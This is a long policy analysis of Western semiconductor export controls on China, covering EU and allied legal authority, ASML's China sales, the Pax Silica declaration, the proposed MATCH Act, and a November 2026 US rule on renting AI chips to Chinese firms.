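China had objected from the start. It requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization and opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron. In March 2023 its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that "China won't just swallow this".

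### Why Brussels does not issue the licences

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and export controls are partly security policy. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets a common list and obliges every member to require licences for the items on it. But national offices handle the applications, investigate violations and prosecute offenders. A government that disliked a control could, in principle, approve every application. The European Commission has acknowledged that it "does not have the necessary legal provisions" to impose uniform controls across the EU.

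A member state can add its own controls in two main ways. Article 4 of the regulation covers unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and does not require the government to notify the Commission. Article 9 allows controls for reasons of public security or human rights, but requires the government to notify the Commission. CSIS had expected Article 4 to appeal to the Dutch, but Schreinemacher's letter cited Articles 9 and 10.

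The broader legal basis suited the Dutch government's aims in the letter, which were to prevent undesirable military uses, avoid unwanted long-term dependencies and maintain Dutch technological leadership. The last two would have been hard to defend as measures against nuclear weapons. The EU publishes national lists so that other members can coordinate with them, but governments often fail to consult one another and their laws differ.

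The EU can also impose sanctions on a particular country or company, but all member governments must agree. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's export controls applied in principle to all countries, and that restricting a single country required sanctions. This helps to explain why the Dutch rules do not formally single out any country.

### What each ally can restrict

The table summarises Allen and Goldston's March 2025 findings, using the four triggers for American controls. "Regime lists" are those of Wassenaar and three similar bodies, and WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

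| Government | By list | By user | By use | By service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regime lists; no power to impose its own chip controls | None, apart from sanctions | WMD, military and cyber-surveillance uses | WMD uses, military uses in embargoed countries, and parts for illegally exported arms |
| Netherlands | EU list plus national additions | None | Same as EU | Same as EU |
| Germany | EU list plus national additions | None | Same as EU | Same as EU |
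| Japan | Regime lists plus national additions | Entities linked to WMD; a military list planned | WMD and some military uses | WMD uses |
| South Korea | Regime lists and, since August 2024, lists agreed by smaller groups | Entities under UN sanctions | WMD uses | WMD uses |
| Taiwan | EU-based lists plus lists for particular countries | Its own entity list | WMD uses | None in export law |

Every government in the table except the EU can restrict advanced equipment by adding it to a control list. South Korea gained clear authority to go beyond the regime lists only in 2024, and by March 2025 it had not used that authority for chips. Taiwan comes closest to an American-style control on a single country, because it requires licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China.

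Controls on services are the weakest part of the allies' laws. A study by DSET, a Taiwanese government-funded institute, found that the Chinese company Bitmain used Taiwanese engineers to help design controlled AI chips remotely, so none of them had to move to China. Taiwan restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chip companies through other laws, but these evidently did not prevent this. For physical equipment, a government can partly restrict servicing by controlling spare parts and software. The Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to supply parts and service for machines already in China.

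Allen and Goldston argue that several allies could restrict services without new legislation. The United States decided in 2022 that helping China to make advanced chips could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. Allies' laws already cover services connected with such weapons, but allied governments interpret the connection more narrowly. Some allied officials admitted that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they had used existing powers for measures they had previously thought would need new laws.

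The officials' admission suggests that political will matters at least as much as legal authority. But governments have practical reasons for caution, since controls on the whole of China would cost their companies sales to ordinary commercial customers and Beijing might retaliate. Former American officials have said that many allied governments do not understand or do not accept the reasons for the China controls. Getting these governments to interpret the law more broadly would probably take persuasive evidence from Washington, as it did with EUV machines in 2019.

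Enforcement also costs money. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in the 2024 financial year, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export office, BAFA, in 2025. Even BIS was struggling with a licensing workload that had roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for that work had barely risen after inflation. In 2024 its staff were still using computer systems from 2006 and 2008. Penalties could also be modest. BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending wafers to a company on the Entity List. The fine was about 3 per cent of the shipments' value.

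### What happened to sales

The delay between announcing the Dutch and Japanese controls and enforcing them gave Chinese companies four to six months to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. That was about 72 per cent more than the $2.9 billion it imported in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Ordinary growth in China's chip industry may explain some of the increase, but the timing strongly suggests stockpiling.

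Sales to China stayed high after the controls took effect. About half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. China accounted for 47 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2024 and 42 per cent a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The Edge Singapore reported that the share was 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. A few expensive machines can change a quarterly figure considerably, so the longer trend is more informative.

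ASML (2025) forecast that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026 after two very strong years. By October 2026 it expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its total annual sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. This figure includes servicing, while the earlier percentages cover only machines, so they are not strictly comparable.

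Much of the decline in China's share of ASML's sales comes from growth elsewhere. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) that ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 55 per cent higher than a year earlier. Growth on that scale would have cut a 42 per cent share to about 27 per cent even if Chinese customers had spent as much as before. ASML expected total sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, which would make a 20 per cent share worth about €9 billion, so China remained a very large customer even though the controls restricted which machines it could buy.

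### Did the deal slow China down?

Chinese companies have continued to make progress. SMIC produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which is far more advanced than the American threshold of 16 nanometres. Allen and Goldston say SMIC had significant foreign technical advice. CXMT has more than doubled its share of the DRAM market in a year. Just Security expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the leading producer of older types of chip, such as those in cars and refrigerators. The United States deliberately allowed for the production of older chips, so that growth is not in itself a failure of the controls, though it may create a different dependence on China.

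A single advanced chip is a poor test of whether the deal worked. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended controls on EUV and immersion lithography machines to slow Chinese production of 7- or 5-nanometre chips "at scale". The deal's success depends on how many working chips China can make and at what cost, but SMIC does not publish the yields needed to judge this.

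Huawei's use of foreign chips is indirect evidence that the equipment controls slowed China. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. The Wire China reported that TSMC had been making chips for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Huawei would have had less reason to risk obtaining chips this way if Chinese factories could have supplied enough of the same quality. The case also shows a serious gap in the controls on finished chips.

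ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the American bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at about the same time that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress and did not threaten ASML, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since Chinese chipmakers have less reason to buy inferior local machines while they can still buy from ASML. But the company has an interest in avoiding new restrictions and reassuring investors.

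China's search for substitutes predates the 2023 deal. Beijing began stockpiling equipment, subsidising its chip industry and studying its weak points after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The deal may have added urgency and given local suppliers customers they would not otherwise have won. In 2023 CSIS estimated that DUV machines from the Chinese manufacturer SMEE were more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese models. In July 2026 rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough caused equipment companies' shares to fall sharply, but that is weak evidence that a working machine exists. So far, there is stronger evidence that the controls slowed advanced production than that they produced a competitive Chinese replacement.

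An EUV machine inside China would change that assessment. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that the US government believed one might be operating there. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Even if one were there, China would probably struggle to keep such a complex machine running for long without ASML's parts, software and engineers.

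## Pax Silica and the MATCH Act: voluntary and forced alignment

Since the 2023 deal on chip equipment, the United States has tried two new ways to bring its allies' policies closer to its own. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is a political declaration on supply chains that friendly governments can sign. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and would extend US controls to their companies if they did not. As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act was part of the annual US defence bill, which was awaiting final votes.

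### Pax Silica: a declaration with few duties

The US State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative, which covers areas from critical minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure.

Sources disagree on which countries founded Pax Silica. The think tank ITIF (2026) names seven: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as attending without signing. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the notice for an event with Helberg the following month, includes Israel among the signatories, so seven is probably right. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts the Netherlands as a member, perhaps because it took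 part in the summit. The Netherlands' absence from the original signatories matters because ASML is based there.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica in January 2026, and India signed in February. India had not taken part in the launch, and Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had not expected it to join so quickly. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

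Such rapid growth suggests that governments give up little by joining. The declaration sets out shared aims, such as reducing dependence on vulnerable suppliers, building up trusted ones and protecting sensitive technology. It contains no control list, licensing standard, deadline or penalty, so a signatory can license the export of a lithography machine to China without breaching it. It also sets no test for what counts as a trusted supplier, so a government can sign without asking who wrote the firmware in its data centres. Wassenaar at least obliges its members to control the items on a common list.

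The State Department presented this looseness as a virtue. Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to a statement carried by LatestLY, an Indian news site. It may well help governments finance mines and factories together, which is most of its stated purpose. But it can align export controls only if each signatory already wants to align them.

### What the MATCH Act would cover

Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April with sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Negotiators softened the bill before adding it to the final defence bill in December. The mechanism described below comes from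 the April texts.

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) combines two kinds of restriction. The first covers particular machines sent anywhere in China, including every deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machine and the tools that cut and fill vertical connections through a chip, which memory makers use to build HBM stacks. Officials would add other equipment if China cannot yet make enough to meet 75 per cent of current demand from all the restricted countries, which also include Russia, or if a chipmaker outside those countries would prefer the market leader's machine to the Chinese one.

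The second restriction covers almost any item within US jurisdiction that is going to a plant run by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or a Chinese maker of chip equipment, or to another Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. SMIC would lose access to the general-purpose machines that the 2022 rules let it buy for its older plants, because the restriction would apply to all its plants regardless of the type of chip they make.

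Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China from the countrywide restrictions. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips in China, would benefit most.

The broad definition of servicing covers repairs, calibration, training, troubleshooting and "updating software or firmware", in person or remotely. A Dutch engineer who sent a patch from the Netherlands to a machine in a Chinese plant would be servicing it. Neither April text has an exception for security fixes, although Wassenaar's members spent four years correcting a similar omission in their controls on intrusion software.

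### From diplomacy to American control

The bill's deadlines run from the day it becomes law:

- **Day 60:** the Commerce and State Departments give Congress a list of the equipment and plants covered.
- **Day 90:** they brief Congress on talks with the allies, which must start immediately, and on any incentives they could offer.
- **Day 150:** Commerce applies the restrictions to American manufacturers, and the two departments report which allies have matched them.
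- **Day 240:** this is the latest possible deadline for an ally that receives the single 90-day extension.

If the president signed the April text on 1 January 2027, the allies would have until 31 May, or until 29 August with an extension. To grant an extension, officials would have to show that the ally was taking concrete steps and that they themselves had acted to prevent stockpiling. The timetable is tight, given that the Netherlands took about seven months in 2023 to turn a political agreement into enforceable rules, even though it wanted that agreement far more than it wants this one.

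An ally would meet the bill's standard if its rules had "the same practical effect" as the American ones. This wording helps governments whose laws do not let them single out China. The Netherlands could keep its licence requirement for all destinations and refuse every application to export to China. But it could no longer judge those applications case by case, because the bill requires a policy of denial. The allies would also need a way to stop servicing, where their export laws are weakest.

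If an ally failed the test, Commerce would have to extend US controls to that ally's equipment. The department could claim authority over a whole machine, or forbid essential American parts in machines bound for China. ASML is exposed to the second method because its San Diego subsidiary makes its light sources. The bill would also let Commerce use a zero de minimis threshold, as it has for some chipmaking machines since December 2024.

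ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties for defiance. Losing access would be the most serious, since neither ASML nor Tokyo Electron could build its current machines without American parts. The Commerce Department could lift the American controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

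The House and Senate versions differ in substance, though ChinaTalk sees the difference as mainly one of tone. Under the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), Commerce must extend its controls unless officials can certify that all the allies have complied. Under the Senate version, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm US national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could decline to make that finding. The House version would also expire after five years, while the Senate's has no end date.

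### A machine cut off from its maker

A DUV machine would keep working at first if ASML stopped servicing it. The machine prints a chip in many layers and has to line up each one with the layer below to within a few nanometres. Parts of the laser wear out, and lenses and sensors drift out of adjustment, so engineers replace parts, recalibrate the machine and update its software.

Without that help, the owner would have only the last software version installed and its existing spare parts. Small errors in alignment would spoil more chips, and each breakdown would last longer. The owner could take parts from other machines, buy from brokers or hire engineers with experience of the equipment. China's stockpiling since 2022 has probably made these workarounds easier.

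Production of the most advanced chips would probably suffer first, because SMIC has to use multi-patterning to make them, and a small misalignment in any pass can ruin the result. A plant making chips for washing machines can tolerate much larger errors and may run for years on improvised repairs.

The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American foreign policy group that supports the bill, writes that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines and that they need constant servicing from ASML. If so, a servicing ban could affect equipment already in China, which a ban on new sales cannot do. But how fast output would fall is unknown, because ASML does not publish failure rates for its machines there and nobody has tested such a ban on a whole national industry.

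A cut-off also has drawbacks for the governments that impose it. ASML's engineers see how customers use the machines, and the company would lose most of that knowledge if the engineers left. Chinese technicians would get better at repairing the equipment, and some of those skills would help them build it.

### The sponsors' argument

The bill's supporters argue mainly that American companies have given up sales that foreign competitors can still make. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls this the "allied gap" in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Baumgartner said the bill would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China" (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

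The Netherlands and Japan already require licences for much of the same equipment as the United States, so the gap is narrower than some of this suggests. The remaining differences are mostly in how officials decide applications, how they treat individual Chinese companies and how they handle servicing. Previous rounds of diplomacy failed to remove these differences, which is the best argument for a deadline.

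The MATCH Act seems to reflect some doubts about compulsion. It describes a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable route to alignment, but provides no money or trade concessions to help secure one. American officials would have five months to find their own inducements, and the other side would know what would happen if the talks failed.

That knowledge might produce an agreement quickly. South Korea faced a milder version of the same choice in December 2024. But a threat also makes it harder for a minister to concede in public. While the bill was still pending, the Dutch government told its parliament that it would not give in.

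### Dutch and Japanese objections

The Dutch government objects chiefly to American officials deciding what a Dutch company may export from the Netherlands. It described the bill's reach over ASML as unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". He said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

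Sjoerdsma also tried to separate the bill from the defence legislation, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely veto. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes him calling this "our main priority now". Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has an interest in publicising disputes between allies, but its account agrees with the Dutch reporting. Ten Dutch MPs proposed a motion asking the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament wrote to Congress in early December, warning that the bill could damage the technological lead it was supposed to protect.

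The second objection is that ASML could lose revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is close to ASML's entire expected revenue from China in 2026, so it is a maximum. Sjoerdsma's warning, reported by Quell, that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all is likewise a worst case, because foreign-owned plants there would remain exempt from the countrywide rules. ASML could also sell some of the machines elsewhere, because demand outside China is growing fast. Servicing income would be harder to replace because it comes from machines already in Chinese plants.

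ASML's third argument is that the bill would speed up the arrival of Chinese rivals, because a ban would give them a large captive market. Supporters can answer that Beijing was paying for substitutes long before the bill and will continue whatever the Dutch allow. Both points are probably true. The disagreement is about whether China would lose more years of advanced production than its toolmakers would gain, and nobody has published a good estimate of either number.

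The bill only partly addresses this problem. Officials would not add a machine to the list if China could already make enough good ones. But the bill itself lists immersion lithography and has no provision for removing it. If a Chinese company began to sell a comparable machine in 2029, the bill would still bar ASML from competing with it.

Japan signed the Pax Silica declaration at the start, yet it faces the same 150-day deadline as the Netherlands because the bill makes no allowance for signatories. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Japan has left most of the public opposition to the Dutch. Its 2023 controls named no country, and open resistance to Washington would draw attention to how much Japanese equipment still goes to China.

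### Nexperia and the fear of retaliation

The Dutch had recently learned how China could respond. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, including Nexperia.

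The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive a week later. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the US rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

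On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's operations there. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China for cutting and packaging, so the ban stopped finished chips from reaching customers. Within weeks, Honda had cut production in North America, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. China began to allow some exports in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce under which the United States suspended the ownership rule. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. Supplies remained unreliable because Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves had stopped cooperating.

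China could not treat ASML in quite the same way, since ASML does not send its machines there for finishing, but Beijing could restrict exports of materials used in chipmaking. In July 2023, a few days after the Netherlands published its rules on DUV machines, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. In October 2025 it announced its own version of the de minimis rule, under which foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Applications involving materials for advanced chips and the machines that make them would be reviewed individually. Beijing suspended the rule the following month as part of the truce.

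Neither episode proves that China would retaliate over the MATCH Act, or that it would target the Netherlands rather than the United States. China's government denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the Dutch have good reason to worry, because the Nexperia ban did serious damage within a month, much of it to carmakers in countries that had taken no part in the dispute. China could treat an ally forced by American law to act the same way as one that acted willingly.

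### Does EU law offer a defence?

The EU has two laws against foreign pressure of this kind, and neither would protect ASML well.

The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex, and lets them sue for the damage those laws cause. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the Commission could add the MATCH Act if Congress passed it. Unless the Commission gave it permission to comply, ASML would then face European penalties for obeying the act and the loss of American components for disobeying it. The statute did not stop Total and other large European companies from leaving Iran when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they needed the American market and American banks more than they needed Iranian business.

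The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt or drop a particular policy. The MATCH Act appears to fit that description closely because it sets out the policy, the deadline and the consequence. The EU could respond with tariffs or by restricting American companies' access to public contracts and services markets.

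The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would be slow to use. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. These steps would take roughly six months before any countermeasure, and the American deadline would arrive after five. The EU could start earlier, since the instrument covers threats, but a majority of governments would have to risk a trade conflict with the United States over a Dutch company. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy already weakens its bargaining position. The United States could also reply that its controls protect national security and are not a trade measure.

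Both laws are therefore more useful in negotiation than in court. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree export restrictions through consultation, but he did not announce any step under either law. Sjoerdsma plans to ask Washington not to enforce the act, which suggests that he does not expect EU law to stop it.

### The vote in Congress

Reports in early December differed on the MATCH Act's chances, partly because the situation changed within a day. On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and that Congress might postpone it until 2027. Sjoerdsma was about to travel to Washington to argue against it. Later that day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act.

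The bill gained support after a hearing on the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass it within days, along with the Chip Security Act and a measure to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The text was due before the House Rules Committee that day, and both chambers still had to vote.

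The December version of the MATCH Act is milder than the April one. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still forbid the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may now export to China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary, cites a South China Morning Post report that this version also presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese plants. As of 9 December 2026, the act was not law, and no ally faced a deadline to comply.

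## The American rule of November 2026 on AI chips abroad

The MATCH Act deals with machines that make chips. The United States has already extended its controls on finished AI chips abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires an American licence for chips in any foreign data centre that rents a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Yet between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to customers in China.

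### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips sent almost anywhere, and it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought practically none. Each middle-tier country had a default limit equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators up to 2027. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also introduced controls on closed AI model weights, the unpublished numbers that determine how a model behaves.

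The tiers offended governments that considered themselves close to Washington. Poland, Israel, India and Singapore were in the middle tier, and only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely between all 27. Nvidia argued that the limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

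The administration also promised a new regime but was slow to produce one. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that he did not think the old rule was "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The November rule formally removes most of it, including the controls on model weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for companies, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so US law can still cover a Taiwanese-made AI chip wherever it is shipped.

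### A licence for renting chips to Chinese companies

American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this on 31 May. But a Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them over the internet to a customer in Shanghai.

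The new rule addresses that arrangement with an end-use control. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will give significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in certain places. These are Macau and the more than 20 countries, including China, that are under a US arms embargo. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers. These checks do not cover the servers' firmware.

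BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Companies therefore need no licence for a common and fairly harmless use, but the exemption may be hard to enforce. The same chips can also train language models, and the data centre's own records may be the only evidence of how they were used.

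### Twelve million TPP in chips

The control applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

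12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion:

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A server usually holds eight accelerators, so a data centre would cross the threshold by renting about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s to Chinese companies. That much computing power is small for the industry but large enough to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same TPP, so those chips came to about 2.7 times the threshold.

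A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve, because it takes fewer chips to reach it. TPP also measures processing speed without accounting for how long the chips are used. By this measure alone, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without triggering the rule, while renting 800 for a week would require a licence. The year on the smaller cluster would provide about 45 times as much computing. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

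### Linked sites, later tenants and foreign servers

BIS counts "linked data centres" together to prevent cloud companies from staying under the threshold by dividing a large order between buildings. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. If a company rents one Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites in Malaysia, each site provides 6.32 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they provide 12.64 million, so the company needs a licence. If the customer instead rented 400 chips from each of two unconnected companies, the sites would probably not count as linked, and training one model on both sets of chips would be much harder.

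The licence requirement can arise long after the chips have left the United States. A data centre in Osaka might buy 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and two years later rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer. It would then need an American licence, even if it had bought the chips from a local dealer and never dealt with an American exporter. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its start, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

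Foreign server makers cannot rely on the de minimis rule, because the new control still applies to an American chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign server. A Taiwanese company needs a licence to ship such a server, whatever its share of American parts, to a Thai data centre that the company knows will rent the prohibited amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The control excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which BIS covers elsewhere.

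This part of the rule applies in allied countries as much as in Malaysia. The allies could not easily copy it, because their own end-use controls mostly cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses. An American official now has the legal power to stop the Osaka data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company, but a Japanese official might not.

### Licences for five countries

The requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips are going, not on who will rent them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser.

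Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian-owned data centre may therefore have to wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor takes delivery. The security argument for this difference is that US authorities can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish it. The American company must also obey the separate control on renting to Chinese customers. But the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local rivals in some fast-growing markets.

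The rule also tightens checks on new chip designs. BIS tells factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for an AI data centre unless they show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based. The designer matters, as the Sophgo case showed when TSMC-made chips reportedly reached Huawei.

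BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and says it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List too. Singapore was one of the first signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, but less than a year later it is on BIS's list of diversion risks. By contrast, Washington loosened its controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates, another signatory, in July.

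### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation into purchases of roughly $2 billion. The Times alleged that Megaspeed had made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Later reports valued Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

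The two allegations raise different legal problems. Anyone who shipped the chips to China without a licence broke rules that already existed. Renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia was far less clearly illegal before the November rule, which now covers it. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. An investigation had already begun in 2024, according to details that the Commerce and Justice Departments released on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected a site in 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, who had led the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice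 Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention Megaspeed, but the timing strongly suggests a connection. The rule went on public display the day the two departments released their account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, and members of Congress were demanding a tougher policy. But Kessler had promised further action on AI chips in July, so the affair may have hastened the rule without being its original cause. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes the odd detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

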